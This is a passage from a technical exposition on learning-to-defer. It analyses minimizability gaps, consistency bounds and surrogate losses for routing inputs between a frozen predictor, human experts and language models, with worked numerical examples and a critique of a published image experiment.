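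The slip does little harm to the method. Montreuil and colleagues train the deferral rule on the recorded costs of the model they have, so they are training toward the rule for the frozen $g$. Their proof of Bayes-consistency assumes unrestricted classes and a model whose excess cost goes to zero, and under those assumptions the two formulas agree. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, which extends deferral to numerical answers, make the same substitution in a proof about a fixed predictor. Replacing the infimum with the predictor's own expected cost fixes that proof without changing the theorem. The slip could still mislead someone who implements the lemma directly, for example by estimating how well the best model of a given type could do on an input and comparing that estimate with the experts.

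### Three costs and the minimizability gap

Write $\hat g$ for the predictor that the first stage chooses. With the deferral rule still unrestricted, the three quantities are:

- The *frozen cost* $V(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}_x[\min\{C_{\hat g}(x),e(x)\}]$, the lowest cost that any rule can reach with this predictor.
- The *best-in-class cost* $V^*=\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}V(g)$, which requires choosing one $g$ and one $r$ together.
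- The *pointwise floor* $V^{\text{pt}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}C_g(x),\,e(x)\}\big]$, which allows a different predictor at every input.

The three quantities always satisfy $V^{\text{pt}}\leq V^*\leq V(\hat g)$. The first inequality holds because every predictor's cost at each input is at least the infimum at that input, so its average cost is at least the average of the infima. The second holds because $\hat g$ is one of the candidates over which $V^*$ takes the infimum. In the example, $V(\hat g)=0.2$, and $V^*$ and $V^{\text{pt}}$ are both 0.

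The difference $V(\hat g)-V^*$ is the price of choosing $g$ without regard to the experts. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound how large it can get for one expert and two labels. The difference $V^*-V^{\text{pt}}$ is the *minimizability gap* of the deferral loss. The same definition works for any loss $L$ and any class $\mathcal H$. Let $C_h(x)$ now stand for the expected loss of a function $h$ at $x$, and let both infima run over the whole class. The gap, written $\mathcal M_L(\mathcal H)$, is then

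$$\inf_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[C_h(x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\inf_{h} C_h(x)\big].$$

The two terms differ only in the order of the infimum and the average, a form that appears in *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024). The order makes no difference for an unrestricted deferral rule, which can choose freely at each input. It does for a limited class of predictors, because choosing "always 1" for region A also settles what happens in region B. (The definition printed in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* lacks the inner infimum. Mao and colleagues had included it in their 2023 paper on two-stage deferral.)

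The gap is never negative, and it is zero if the class contains all functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, relates it to the *approximation error*, the amount by which the best-in-class loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss. The gap equals the approximation error minus the average, over inputs, of the amount by which the class's lowest expected loss at each input exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss there, so it is at most the approximation error.

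The gap and the approximation error can differ, as the example's predictors show when judged on their own errors, without the expert. The best predictor has an error of 0.4. At each input one of the predictors is right, so the average of the infima is 0 and the gap is 0.4. The Bayes-optimal error is 0 because the region determines the label, so the approximation error is also 0.4. Removing "always 0" from the class leaves the best error and the approximation error at 0.4. But only one predictor is now available at every input, so the average of the infima rises to 0.4 and the gap falls to 0. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that a class is rich enough for the task or that its members all err on the same inputs.

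A system can reach the pointwise floor unless it is limited to a single member of $\mathcal G$. Suppose the developers store both predictors and enter the second as an additional agent with no fee. The deferral rule can then use "always 1" in region A and "always 0" in region B, which gives a cost of 0 without consulting the expert.

### Where the published guarantee puts the loss

A consistency bound limits the excess deferral loss by the excess of the losses that training actually minimises. Mao and colleagues prove one for the two stages together. Let $\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(g,r)$ be the expected deferral loss of a system, $\mathcal E_{c_0}(g)$ the expected cost of the predictor alone, and let a star mark the best-in-class value. In the notation used here, with $\mathcal R$ for the class of deferral rules, the bound is

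$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(g,r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal G,\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}(\mathcal G,\mathcal R)\;\leq\;\underbrace{\mathcal E_{c_0}(g)-\mathcal E^*_{c_0}(\mathcal G)}_{\text{first-stage excess}}+\underbrace{\mathcal M_{c_0}(\mathcal G)}_{\text{first-stage gap}}+\;\overline\Gamma(\cdots).$$

The last term depends on how well the second stage minimised its surrogate loss. We assume it is zero, which means the developers found the best rule for their predictor.

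In the example, the left side is $0.2-0+0=0.2$. On the right, the first-stage excess is zero because "always 1" is the best predictor in its class, and the first-stage gap is 0.4. The inequality holds, since $0.2\leq 0.4$, but the gap makes up the entire right side. Each stage is optimal for its own task, yet the system's cost is 0.2 higher than that of another pair from the same classes.

The slack between 0.2 and 0.4 comes from one step in the proof. Mao and colleagues use the fact that, at each input,

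$$\min\{C_g(x),e(x)\}-\min\Big\{\inf_{g'\in\mathcal G}C_{g'}(x),\,e(x)\Big\}\;\leq\;C_g(x)-\inf_{g'\in\mathcal G}C_{g'}(x).$$

The right side measures how much worse the predictor does than the best member of the class at that input. The left side includes only the part of this that the expert doesn't correct. In region A both are zero. In region B the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1, because the expert gets right half of the cases that the model would get wrong. Multiplying by the region's share of 0.4 gives 0.2 and 0.4.

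The paper also gives a shorter bound for practical use. If the first-stage excess is at most $\epsilon_1$ and the second-stage excess is at most $\epsilon_2$, the excess deferral loss is at most $\epsilon_1+\overline\Gamma(\epsilon_2)$. This bound requires the minimizability gaps to be zero. Applying it to the example with $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=0$, without checking that condition, would lead to the conclusion that the system is the best possible, although its true excess is 0.2. The bound of Montreuil and colleagues contains the same first-stage gap. They consider it reasonable to assume that a trained model's excess loss vanishes, but for a limited class this assumption does not reduce the gap.

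The earlier bound for classification, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses the surrogate loss that trains $g$, and the gap in that loss can make the bound uninformative. Suppose the first stage fits one probability of label 1, the same for all inputs, by minimising cross-entropy. The best value is 0.6, so the predictor is again "always 1". Its average cross-entropy is $-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$. Fitting a separate probability for each region could bring this arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap is about 0.673. For cross-entropy, the bound allows a first-stage shortfall of $t$ to produce a deferral shortfall of up to $\sqrt{2t}$. Here that is about 1.16, which is more than 1, the maximum cost of a system without fees.

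### An expert who guesses everywhere

Now suppose the expert is right half the time in both regions. With "always 1" frozen, the optimal rule keeps region A and sends region B to the expert, and the cost is 0.2 as before. With "always 0" frozen, it keeps region B and sends region A to the expert, at a cost of $0.6\times 0.5=0.3$. The first stage therefore picked the better predictor, and the best-in-class cost $V^*$ is 0.2. The pointwise floor is still 0, because at each input some member of $\mathcal G$ is right, so the minimizability gap of the deferral loss rises from 0 to 0.2.

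With the second expert, the left side of the published bound is $0.2-0.2+0.2=0.2$ and the right side is 0.4, the same totals as with the first. The left side always equals the system's cost minus the pointwise floor, because the gap is defined as the best-in-class cost minus that floor. With the first expert, the developers could have avoided the whole 0.2 by freezing the other predictor, but with the second they could have avoided none of it without enlarging $\mathcal G$ or adding an agent. To find out which case they are in, developers have to estimate $V^*$, for instance by running the second stage on several candidate predictors and comparing the finished systems, which takes only two runs in this example.

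### When the three costs coincide

The simplest remedy is a richer class. If $\mathcal G$ also contains a predictor that returns 1 in region A and 0 in region B, the first stage will choose it because it makes no errors, and all three costs are 0 whichever expert is available. In general, the three costs coincide if the first-stage gap is zero and $\hat g$ has the best-in-class cost. The difference $C_{\hat g}(x)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}C_g(x)$ then averages to zero, and since it is never negative, it is zero at almost every input. No other predictor in $\mathcal G$ is better than $\hat g$ at those inputs, so no choice of expert would make another predictor preferable.

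That argument assumes the first stage minimises the expected cost $c_0$. In practice it minimises a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, and the two can have different minimisers within a limited class. The first stage may therefore not select an ideal $g$ even if the class contains one.

A richer class is sufficient but not necessary for the frozen cost to equal the pointwise floor. It is enough that, at almost every input, either $\hat g$ or the lowest-cost expert is at least as good as every member of $\mathcal G$. The predictor therefore has to be good only on the inputs that are not deferred.

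A third expert, right half the time in region A and always right in region B, meets this condition. "Always 1" handles region A and the expert handles region B, both without errors. The table compares the three experts, with "always 1" frozen and the second stage carried out perfectly in each case.

| The expert is right | Frozen cost $V(\hat g)$ | Best-in-class cost $V^*$ | Pointwise floor $V^{\text{pt}}$ | Gap of the deferral loss | Right side of the bound |
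|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always in A, half the time in B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| half the time in A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| half the time in A, always in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last column is constant because the first-stage gap depends on the predictors and the data but not on the expert. When this gap is large, freezing $g$ may therefore raise the best achievable cost substantially, but whether it does depends on the experts.

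Fees make full agreement rarer, because an expert who charges a fee costs more than a predictor that is correct without one. If the third expert charges 0.1, region B costs 0.1 per case and the system costs $0.4\times 0.1=0.04$. "Always 0" would be far worse, at 0.36, so the frozen and best-in-class costs are both 0.04, while the pointwise floor stays at 0.

### When the class of deferral rules is limited too

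So far $r$ could be any function of the input. In practice it comes from a hypothesis class $\mathcal R$, which adds a second source of loss. The most restrictive useful class contains two rules, "keep everything" and "defer everything". Mao and colleagues require only that $\mathcal R$ be *regular*, meaning that for every input and every agent, some rule in the class sends that input to that agent. The two-rule class is regular and leaves the pointwise floor unchanged, but neither of its rules can treat region A differently from region B.

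When the expert guesses everywhere and the base predictor is frozen at "always 1", keeping everything has a cost of 0.4 and deferring everything has a cost of 0.5, so the best available rule has a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The additional 0.2 is the minimizability gap of the deferral loss with $g$ held fixed. For "always 0", the corresponding costs are 0.6 and 0.5, so the best-in-class cost over both classes is also 0.4. Of this 0.4 above the floor of 0, 0.2 comes from the limits of $\mathcal G$ and 0.2 from those of $\mathcal R$.

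The two limits can also interact, because choosing $g$ with the experts in mind lowers the cost only to the extent that the deferral rule can make use of the choice. With the original expert, who is always right in region A, deferring everything has a cost of 0.2 whichever predictor the developers froze, and keeping everything has a cost of 0.4 or 0.6. "Always 0" loses its advantage because that advantage depends on a rule that tells the regions apart. Freezing the wrong predictor now adds no cost, but only because the best-in-class cost has risen from 0 to 0.2.

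The clinic's loss of about 0.02 per patient from using a single cut-off was due entirely to the limits of $\mathcal R$. In a two-stage system, enlarging $\mathcal R$ can lower the cost only to $V(\hat g)$. Lowering it further requires a different predictor, a better or cheaper expert, or another agent.

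## Training the deferral rule

Once $g$ is frozen, the second stage can at best reach the frozen cost $V(\hat g)$, and how close it comes depends largely on the surrogate loss. The simple surrogate in the clinic example raises the share of whichever agent had the lowest cost on a record, regardless of how much lower that cost was. It therefore has the weakness described earlier for a small language model that succeeds with probability 0.60 and a medium one with probability 0.90. The surrogate favours the small model because that model is most often the cheapest one to succeed. A better loss has to use the sizes of the costs.

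### Weighting each agent by one minus its cost

The 2023 two-stage method of Mao and colleagues gives each agent a weight that falls as its cost rises. Write $s_j(x)=e^{r(x,j)}/\sum_k e^{r(x,k)}$ for the share of agent $j$. With the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the share, their second-stage loss is

$$L_{1-c}(r,x,y) = -\sum_{j=0}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\log s_j(x).$$

Each term falls as its agent's share rises, and is weighted by $1-c_j$. An agent with no cost gets full weight, and an agent with a cost of 1 gets none. Leaving fees aside, the average weight is 0.90 for the medium language model and 0.60 for the other, so the medium model ends up with the larger share, $0.90/(0.90+0.60) = 0.60$.

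Gradient descent needs the slope of this loss in each score. Raising the score of agent $i$ by a small amount changes $-\log s_j$ at the rate $s_i-1[i=j]$. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{1-c}}{\partial r(x,i)} = (J+1-T)\,s_i(x) - (1-c_i), \qquad T=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j,$$

where $T$ is the total cost of all agents on the record and $J+1-T$ is the sum of the weights. The score of agent $i$ rises if its share is below its part of the total weight and falls if it is above. Over many records with the same $x$, the pulls balance at the *target shares*

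$$s_i^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[1-c_i\mid x]}{\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}[1-c_j\mid x]}.$$

The agent with the lowest expected cost has the largest target share, so a rule that matches the target shares is Bayes-optimal for the frozen predictor. Keeping the predictor's score fixed doesn't limit the shares, because they depend only on differences between scores.

The proof in the 2023 paper treats the target shares as probabilities, so it requires the expected weights to be nonnegative. Fees can violate this condition, because an expert who charges a fee and gives a wrong answer costs more than 1 and so gets a negative weight. On the clinic record where all three agents are wrong, the costs are 1, 1.05 and 1.20, and the weights are 0, −0.05 and −0.20. The loss on this record is $0.05\log s_1+0.20\log s_2$, which falls without limit as the two doctors' shares approach zero. A flexible network could keep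 lowering its training loss by reducing these shares further, without improving any decision.

The remedy is to subtract the costs from a larger number. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) uses the weight $C_0-c_j$, where $C_0$ is an upper bound on every cost. In the clinic the highest possible cost is 1.20, and with $C_0=1.20$ the weights on that record become 0.20, 0.15 and 0.

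### Weighting each agent by the cost of all the others

Another loss follows from rewriting the deferral loss itself. Mao and colleagues derived it in 2024 for numerical answers, and Montreuil and colleagues use it in their multi-task method. Let

$$\tau_j = T - c_j = \sum_{i\neq j} c_i$$

be the total cost of all agents except $j$. The deferral loss is $c_{r(x)}$, the cost of the chosen agent, and the aim is to express it through the indicators $1[r(x)\neq j]$, which a logistic loss can replace.

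Exactly one of these indicators is zero, the one for the chosen agent. Therefore

$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,1[r(x)\neq j] = \sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j - \tau_{r(x)}.$$

Every cost appears in the weights of the $J$ other agents, so the $\tau_j$ add up to $JT$. Since $\tau_{r(x)}=T-c_{r(x)}$, the right side equals $(J-1)T+c_{r(x)}$, and rearranging gives

$$c_{r(x)} = \sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,1[r(x)\neq j] - (J-1)\,T.$$

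For the melanoma patient in the first example, the costs are 1, 1.05 and 0.20, which add up to 2.25. Subtracting each cost from this total gives the weights 1.25, 1.20 and 2.05. If the rule picks the dermatologist, the weights of the other two options add up to $1.25+1.20=2.45$, and subtracting 2.25 leaves 0.20, the dermatologist's cost.

With $g$ frozen, the last term is the same whatever the rule does, so training can ignore it. Replacing each indicator with the logistic loss gives

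$$L_{\tau}(r,x,y) = -\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\log s_j(x).$$

The replacement is an upper bound if the logarithm has base 2. When the rule does not pick agent $j$, some other agent has a score at least as high, so $s_j\leq 1/2$ and $-\log_2 s_j\geq 1$. Changing the base only rescales the loss. Its gradient, with natural logarithms, is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\tau}}{\partial r(x,i)} = J\,T\,s_i(x)-\tau_i,$$

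and the target shares are $\mathbb{E}[\tau_i\mid x]/\sum_j\mathbb{E}[\tau_j\mid x]$. An agent with a low expected cost leaves a high total for the others, so the largest share again belongs to the Bayes-optimal choice. The weights cannot be negative, whatever the fees.

The two losses are closely related. The derivation works for any weights $K-c_j$ in which $K$ does not depend on the rule's choice:

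$$c_{r(x)} = \sum_{j=0}^{J}(K-c_j)\,1[r(x)\neq j] + T - JK.$$

Setting $K=1$ gives the one-minus-cost loss, and setting $K=T$ gives the $\tau$-weighted loss. The two losses therefore penalise the same decisions by the same amounts, and they differ only once the logistic loss replaces the indicators.

### How clearly the losses separate the agents

Suppose the model is right, two experts are wrong, and neither expert charges a fee, so the costs are 0 for the model and 1 for each expert. The one-minus-cost weights are 1, 0 and 0, which are also the target shares. The $\tau$ weights are 2, 1 and 1, which give target shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. With ten experts who are all wrong, the model's $\tau$ weight is 10 and each expert's is 9. All eleven weights add up to 100, so the model's target share is 0.10 and each expert's is 0.09.

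| Who is right (no fees) | Targets with weights $1-c_j$ | Targets with weights $\tau_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model, two experts wrong | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Only the model, ten experts wrong | 1 for the model, 0 for each expert | 0.10 for the model, 0.09 for each expert |
| Ten experts, model wrong | 0 for the model, 0.10 for each expert | 0 for the model, 0.10 for each expert |
| All eleven agents | 0.09 for each | none: all weights are zero |
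| No agent, out of eleven | none: all weights are zero | 0.09 for each |

For both losses, the gradient in the score of agent $i$ is

$$\big(c_i - T s_i\big) + K\big((J+1)s_i-1\big).$$

Only the second part contains $K$, and it moves every share towards $1/(J+1)$. If training starts with equal scores, this part is zero and both losses raise the model's share at the same rate. With ten wrong experts, the model's share starts at 0.091. The $\tau$-weighted loss stops raising it at 0.10, but the one-minus-cost loss keeps raising it towards 1.

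Targets of 0.10 and 0.09 still give the right choice, but the corresponding scores differ by only $\ln(10/9)\approx 0.11$, compared with $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for two experts. With ten experts, a small error in fitting the scores can therefore send the case to the wrong agent.

A larger $K$ flattens the targets of the $\tau$-weighted loss, but they are flatter than those of the one-minus-cost loss only when the expected total cost at an input is above 1. For the clinic's clear pictures, the expected costs are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.22, a total of 0.45. The $\tau$ targets are 0.39, 0.36 and 0.26, while the one-minus-cost targets are closer together at 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. For unpigmented lesions, the total is exactly 1 and both losses have targets of 0.30, 0.325 and 0.375. Adding an expert increases the total unless that expert is free and never wrong, so the $\tau$-weighted loss can suit a pool of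 accurate agents until the pool becomes large.

Adding experts can also flatten the one-minus-cost targets, because all the agents who are right share the same total weight. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found a similar problem in one-stage training, where one set of shares covers both the labels and the experts. They trained a small image classifier on ImageNet with simulated dog experts. Each expert was right on 85 percent of images of five kinds of dog and 75 percent of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Each new expert specialized in different kinds of dog, so the best achievable accuracy could only rise. But when trained with more experts, the classifier became less accurate, and so did the whole system. In two-stage training the predictor is frozen, so it cannot deteriorate in this way, but the deferral rule still has to distinguish between agents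 whose target shares are close together.

Records on which the most agents are correct have the largest influence on training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* calculates that if six of eight experts are right, the one-stage gradient gives the record seven times the usual weight. The one-minus-cost loss has a similar imbalance. Without fees, its weights add up to the number of correct agents. A record on which the model and six experts are right therefore has seven times the total weight of one on which a single agent is right, even though the second record provides much more information about which agent to choose.

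Liu and colleagues limit this effect by rewarding only one correct expert per record, the one with the highest score at that point in training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* argues that the gradient then pushes down the scores of the other correct experts. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score can therefore keep down the score of an equally good one.

Mao and colleagues' 2023 method also allows other functions in place of the logarithm. With the mean absolute error, $1-s_j$, the choice of $K$ no longer matters, because

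$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}(K-c_j)(1-s_j) = \sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j s_j + JK - T.$$

Apart from terms that the rule cannot change, this is the expected cost of picking an agent at random according to the shares. It is close to the deferral loss, but training with it corrects confident mistakes slowly. Its gradient in the score of agent $i$ is $s_i\,(c_i-\sum_j c_js_j)$, which is tiny when $s_i$ is tiny. If the dermatologist has a share of 0.01 for the melanoma patient and the model has 0.98, the gradient in the dermatologist's score is about −0.008, compared with about −0.79 for the one-minus-cost logistic loss. In 2025, Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed a loss for costs based on errors, with the aim of getting stronger guarantees.

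### Estimating each agent's cost

Developers can avoid the competition between agents by estimating each agent's expected cost separately. They fit a function $\hat c_j(x)$ to the recorded costs of agent $j$, usually by minimising the squared error. The mean minimises expected squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough class of functions, $\hat c_j(x)$ approaches $\bar c_j(x)=\mathbb{E}[c_j\mid x]$. The deferral rule assigns $x$ to the agent with the smallest estimated cost.

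The rule's excess cost at an input is at most twice the largest estimation error there. Let $\hat\jmath$ be the agent with the smallest estimate, $j^*$ the agent with the smallest expected cost, and $\varepsilon=\max_j|\hat c_j(x)-\bar c_j(x)|$. Then

$$\bar c_{\hat\jmath}(x)\;\leq\;\hat c_{\hat\jmath}(x)+\varepsilon\;\leq\;\hat c_{j^*}(x)+\varepsilon\;\leq\;\bar c_{j^*}(x)+2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the definition of $\varepsilon$. The middle step holds because $\hat\jmath$ has the smallest estimate. The two errors can add up. For example, if the chosen agent's estimate is 0.05 too low and the best agent's is 0.05 too high, the chosen agent can be almost 0.10 worse than the best one.

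If the best agent's expected cost is more than $2\varepsilon$ below every other agent's, the rule always chooses the best agent. For the clinic's blurred pictures, the general doctor's expected cost is 0.15 and the next best agent's is 0.22, so estimates with errors below 0.035 always lead to the right choice. For the clear pictures, the difference is only 0.03, so the errors must stay below 0.015, but confusing the two best agents also adds only 0.03 to the expected cost.

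Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *CARROT*, use this method to choose between language models. They assume that the expected costs vary smoothly with the input and that there is a limit on how often the margin, the difference between the two lowest expected costs, is small. Under these assumptions, they prove that choosing the model with the lowest estimated cost is *minimax rate-optimal*, meaning that no method's worst-case excess cost can shrink faster, apart from constant factors, as the training set grows.

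#### Changing fees and new experts

Developers don't need to estimate a fixed fee, so they can estimate only the agents' errors and add the current fees when a case arrives. If the dermatologist's fee rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the expected cost of sending an unpigmented lesion to the dermatologist rises from 0.25 to 0.40. With the same error estimates, the rule then sends these lesions to the general doctor, whose expected cost is 0.35. A rule trained with the one-minus-cost loss gives only the ratios between the weights, which don't determine the costs, so developers would have to refit the rule after a change in fees.

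The advantage is greater if an operator wants to compare many trade-offs between quality and price. As Somerstep and colleagues point out, minimising the combined cost directly requires a new router for every trade-off, whereas one set of estimates works for all of them. In their application, the price must also be estimated, because a language model's charge depends on the length of its answer. They tested the method on SPROUT, which contains about 45,000 prompts and 13 models. Their router matched or exceeded the performance of GPT-4o, then a leading model, on each of the main benchmarks they compared, at 30 percent of the cost.

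With separate estimates, adding an expert requires one new estimate, and the old ones remain valid. With either weighted loss, adding an expert changes every target share. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) introduced UniRoute, which uses separate estimates. UniRoute groups similar queries into clusters and estimates each model's error rate in each cluster. The paper bounds the excess risk that results from replacing the true error rates with cluster averages.

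*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* brings separate estimates into one-stage training by giving each expert its own score between 0 and 1, trained to predict whether that expert will be right. Changing one expert's score then does not affect the others. In the paper's comparison with five losses based on shared scores, only this method both remained stable as experts were added and improved on the classifier alone in every test with real data.

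#### When estimating costs wastes effort

A deferral rule only has to know which agent is cheapest, but regression tries to get every cost right, including where the choice is obvious. This can do harm if the functions available are too simple. Consider four equally common inputs, at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. The model is right on the first two and the only expert, who charges nothing, is right on the other two. Fitting a straight line to each agent's costs by least squares gives these estimates:

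| Input | True cost: model | Expert | Estimate: model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

The rule keeps the input at 2, where the model is wrong, and its average cost is 0.25. A steeper line would get this input right but would predict far more than 1 for the model at 10. Squared error penalises that heavily, even though the decision at 10 would still be correct. A deferral rule with linear scores can place a cut-off between 1 and 2 and have an average cost of 0. Both weighted losses lead to such a rule, because they give the agent that is right a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, so their value can approach zero only if the rule gets all four inputs right.

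The failure is partly due to the straight lines, since a logistic curve for each agent's chance of error would also have led to the right choices. More generally, estimating each agent's cost takes unnecessary effort when the costs follow a complicated pattern but the choice between agents follows a simple one. For example, if blurred pictures are harder for every agent, each estimate has to capture the effect of blur, even though blur may not change which agent is best.

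### The 2023 image experiment

Mao and colleagues tested the one-minus-cost loss in the image experiment whose CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier. The experiment also covered SVHN, a collection of photographs of house-number digits. All the models were residual networks (ResNets), a standard design for image recognition. The predictor and the deferral rule had 4 layers each, and the three experts had 10, 16 and 28. The researchers trained the rule with the score-based, logistic version of the loss. Training ran for 50 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, without the common step of adding altered copies of the images.

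In the runs with a penalty for deferring, the penalties for the three experts were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 on SVHN, with larger penalties for larger networks. The table gives the percentage of images that the system classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Data and fees | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no fees | 70.56 | 72.63 | 75.84 | 77.68 |
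| SVHN, no fees | 91.12 | 91.85 | 92.77 | 93.30 |
| CIFAR-10, with fees | 70.56 | 71.73 | 72.31 | 72.42 |
| SVHN, with fees | 91.12 | 91.66 | 92.05 | 92.19 |

Without fees, deferring to three experts removed about a quarter of the predictor's errors on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. The standard deviation over the three runs was at most 0.35 percentage points, too small for chance variation between runs to explain the gains. With fees, deferring to three experts removed about 12 percent of the errors on SVHN and 6 percent on CIFAR-10.

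Without fees, accuracy is one minus the expected deferral loss, so it measures what the rule was meant to improve. When consulting an expert carries a fee, accuracy leaves out that part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, three experts reduced the error rate by 1.86 percentage points, and each consultation added a fee of at least 0.30. The deferral loss therefore fell only if the system deferred fewer than about 6.2 percent of the images ($0.0186/0.30$). On SVHN the limit is 10.7 percent. The paper gives no deferral rates, so the reader cannot tell whether deferring reduced the loss.

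The paper also does not report how accurate each expert was alone. If ResNet-28 classified more than 77.68 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, sending every image to it would have beaten the learned rule in the test with no penalty for deferring. The gain from adding experts could then come mostly from the larger networks rather than from choosing well between them.

Mao and colleagues did not compare their method with any other, saying they knew of no established baseline for two-stage deferral. They could have used several simple ones, including the best single expert, random allocation at the same deferral rate and a threshold on the predictor's confidence. A comparison with separate cost estimates would have shown whether the weighted loss itself helped. They also acknowledge that developers usually choose the cost function by cross-validation, which means trying several versions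 on held-out data. A fee chosen this way is a tuning parameter and need not equal the actual cost of a consultation.

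## What the consistency guarantees promise

Theorems connect the second-stage losses to the deferral loss through three properties: Bayes-consistency, an H-consistency bound and realizable consistency. A loss may have only some of them. The one-minus-cost logistic loss of 2023 has the first two but lacks realizable consistency, so minimizing it can fail to find a rule that never makes a mistake, even when such a rule exists and data is unlimited.

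### Three properties tested on one example

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1 and 10, and consulting the only expert adds no penalty. This invented example keeps the arithmetic short.

| Input | Probability | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0.1 | wrong | right |
| 10 | 0.8 | right | right |

The deferral rule subtracts the model's score from the expert's, $f(x)=r(x,1)-r(x,0)$, and defers when $f(x)$ is positive. Any rule that leaves $x=0$ to the model and defers $x=1$ to the expert has zero loss, since both are right at $x=10$. The linear function $f(x)=x-0.5$ gives such a rule.

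The one-minus-cost logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{f})$ when only the model is right and $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ when only the expert is right. When both are right, it is the sum of these terms, which has a minimum of $2\ln 2\approx 1.386$ at $f=0$.

**Bayes-consistency** requires that minimising the surrogate loss over all functions also minimises the deferral loss. The 2023 loss is Bayes-consistent. With all functions available, training lowers $f(0)$ and raises $f(1)$ without limit, and sets $f(10)$ to 0, so every decision is right.

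Now let the class contain only straight lines. The line with the lowest surrogate loss has $f(0)\approx-0.111$, $f(1)\approx-0.099$ and $f(10)\approx 0.013$. It leaves input 1 with the model, which is wrong there, so the deferral loss is 0.1, although another line has zero deferral loss. A line that crosses zero between 0 and 1 has a value at 10 at least ten times its value at 1, and the surrogate penalises that larger value in 80 percent of cases. Bayes-consistency does not cover this failure, because it compares rules only with the best of all functions. It also gives no rate, so it does not show how much excess deferral loss can remain when the excess surrogate loss is small.

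An **H-consistency bound** addresses both omissions. For a class $\mathcal R$ of deferral rules, it states that every $r$ in the class and every distribution satisfy

$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}(\mathcal R)\;\leq\;\Gamma\big(\mathcal E_L(r)-\mathcal E^*_L(\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_L(\mathcal R)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$ and $\mathcal M$ is the minimizability gap. With all functions in the class, both gaps are zero and the bound implies Bayes-consistency.

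For the straight lines, the surrogate's gap remains. The best line has an average surrogate loss of about 1.247, while minimising separately at each input would give $0.8\times1.386\approx1.109$, so the gap is about 0.138. For this loss with one expert and no fee, $\Gamma(t)=2\sqrt t$ is valid, as the derivation below shows. The bound then has 0.1 on the left and $2\sqrt{0.138}\approx0.74$ on the right, so it holds but does not force the deferral loss to zero.

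In ordinary classification, the gap is zero if the class contains a perfect classifier and is *closed under scaling*, which means that multiplying any of its functions by a constant gives another member. Multiplying the perfect classifier's scores by ever larger numbers drives the logistic loss to zero on every example, because each example has one right label. In deferral, several agents can be right at once, and at input 10 larger scores raise the loss. Mao and colleagues therefore noted in 2025 that the gap may not be zero even when a zero-cost rule exists, so an H-consistency bound does not imply realizable consistency.

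A surrogate loss has **realizable consistency** if, whenever the class contains a rule with zero expected deferral loss, any sequence of rules whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest value in the class also has a deferral loss that approaches zero. The 2023 loss lacks this property here. Long and Servedio proposed the property for classification in 2013. It applies to limited classes, but it gives no guarantee when no rule in the class has zero expected deferral loss.

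A deliberately bad loss shows how much that leaves open. Take one expert and weight the logistic terms by squared costs:

$$c_0^2\ln(1+e^{-f})+c_1^2\ln(1+e^{f}).$$

A squared cost is zero exactly when the cost is zero, so scaling a zero-cost rule still drives the loss to zero, and the loss is realizable-consistent. But it is not Bayes-consistent. If the model is wrong 30 percent of the time, and the expert is always right but has a deferral cost of 0.4, the expected costs are 0.30 for the model and 0.40 for the expert, so the system should keep the case. The expected squared costs are 0.30 and 0.16, so training defers it. Neither more data nor a richer hypothesis class would help. According to Mao and colleagues, an early deferral loss by Madras and colleagues is also realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent.

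### The 2023 bound in numbers

The 2023 bound covers both training stages. Write $w_j=1-c_j$ for the weight of expert $j$, and let $\underline w_j$ and $\overline w_j$ be the lowest and highest values this weight can take. If both stages use the logistic loss and the gaps of both losses are zero, the bound of Mao and colleagues is

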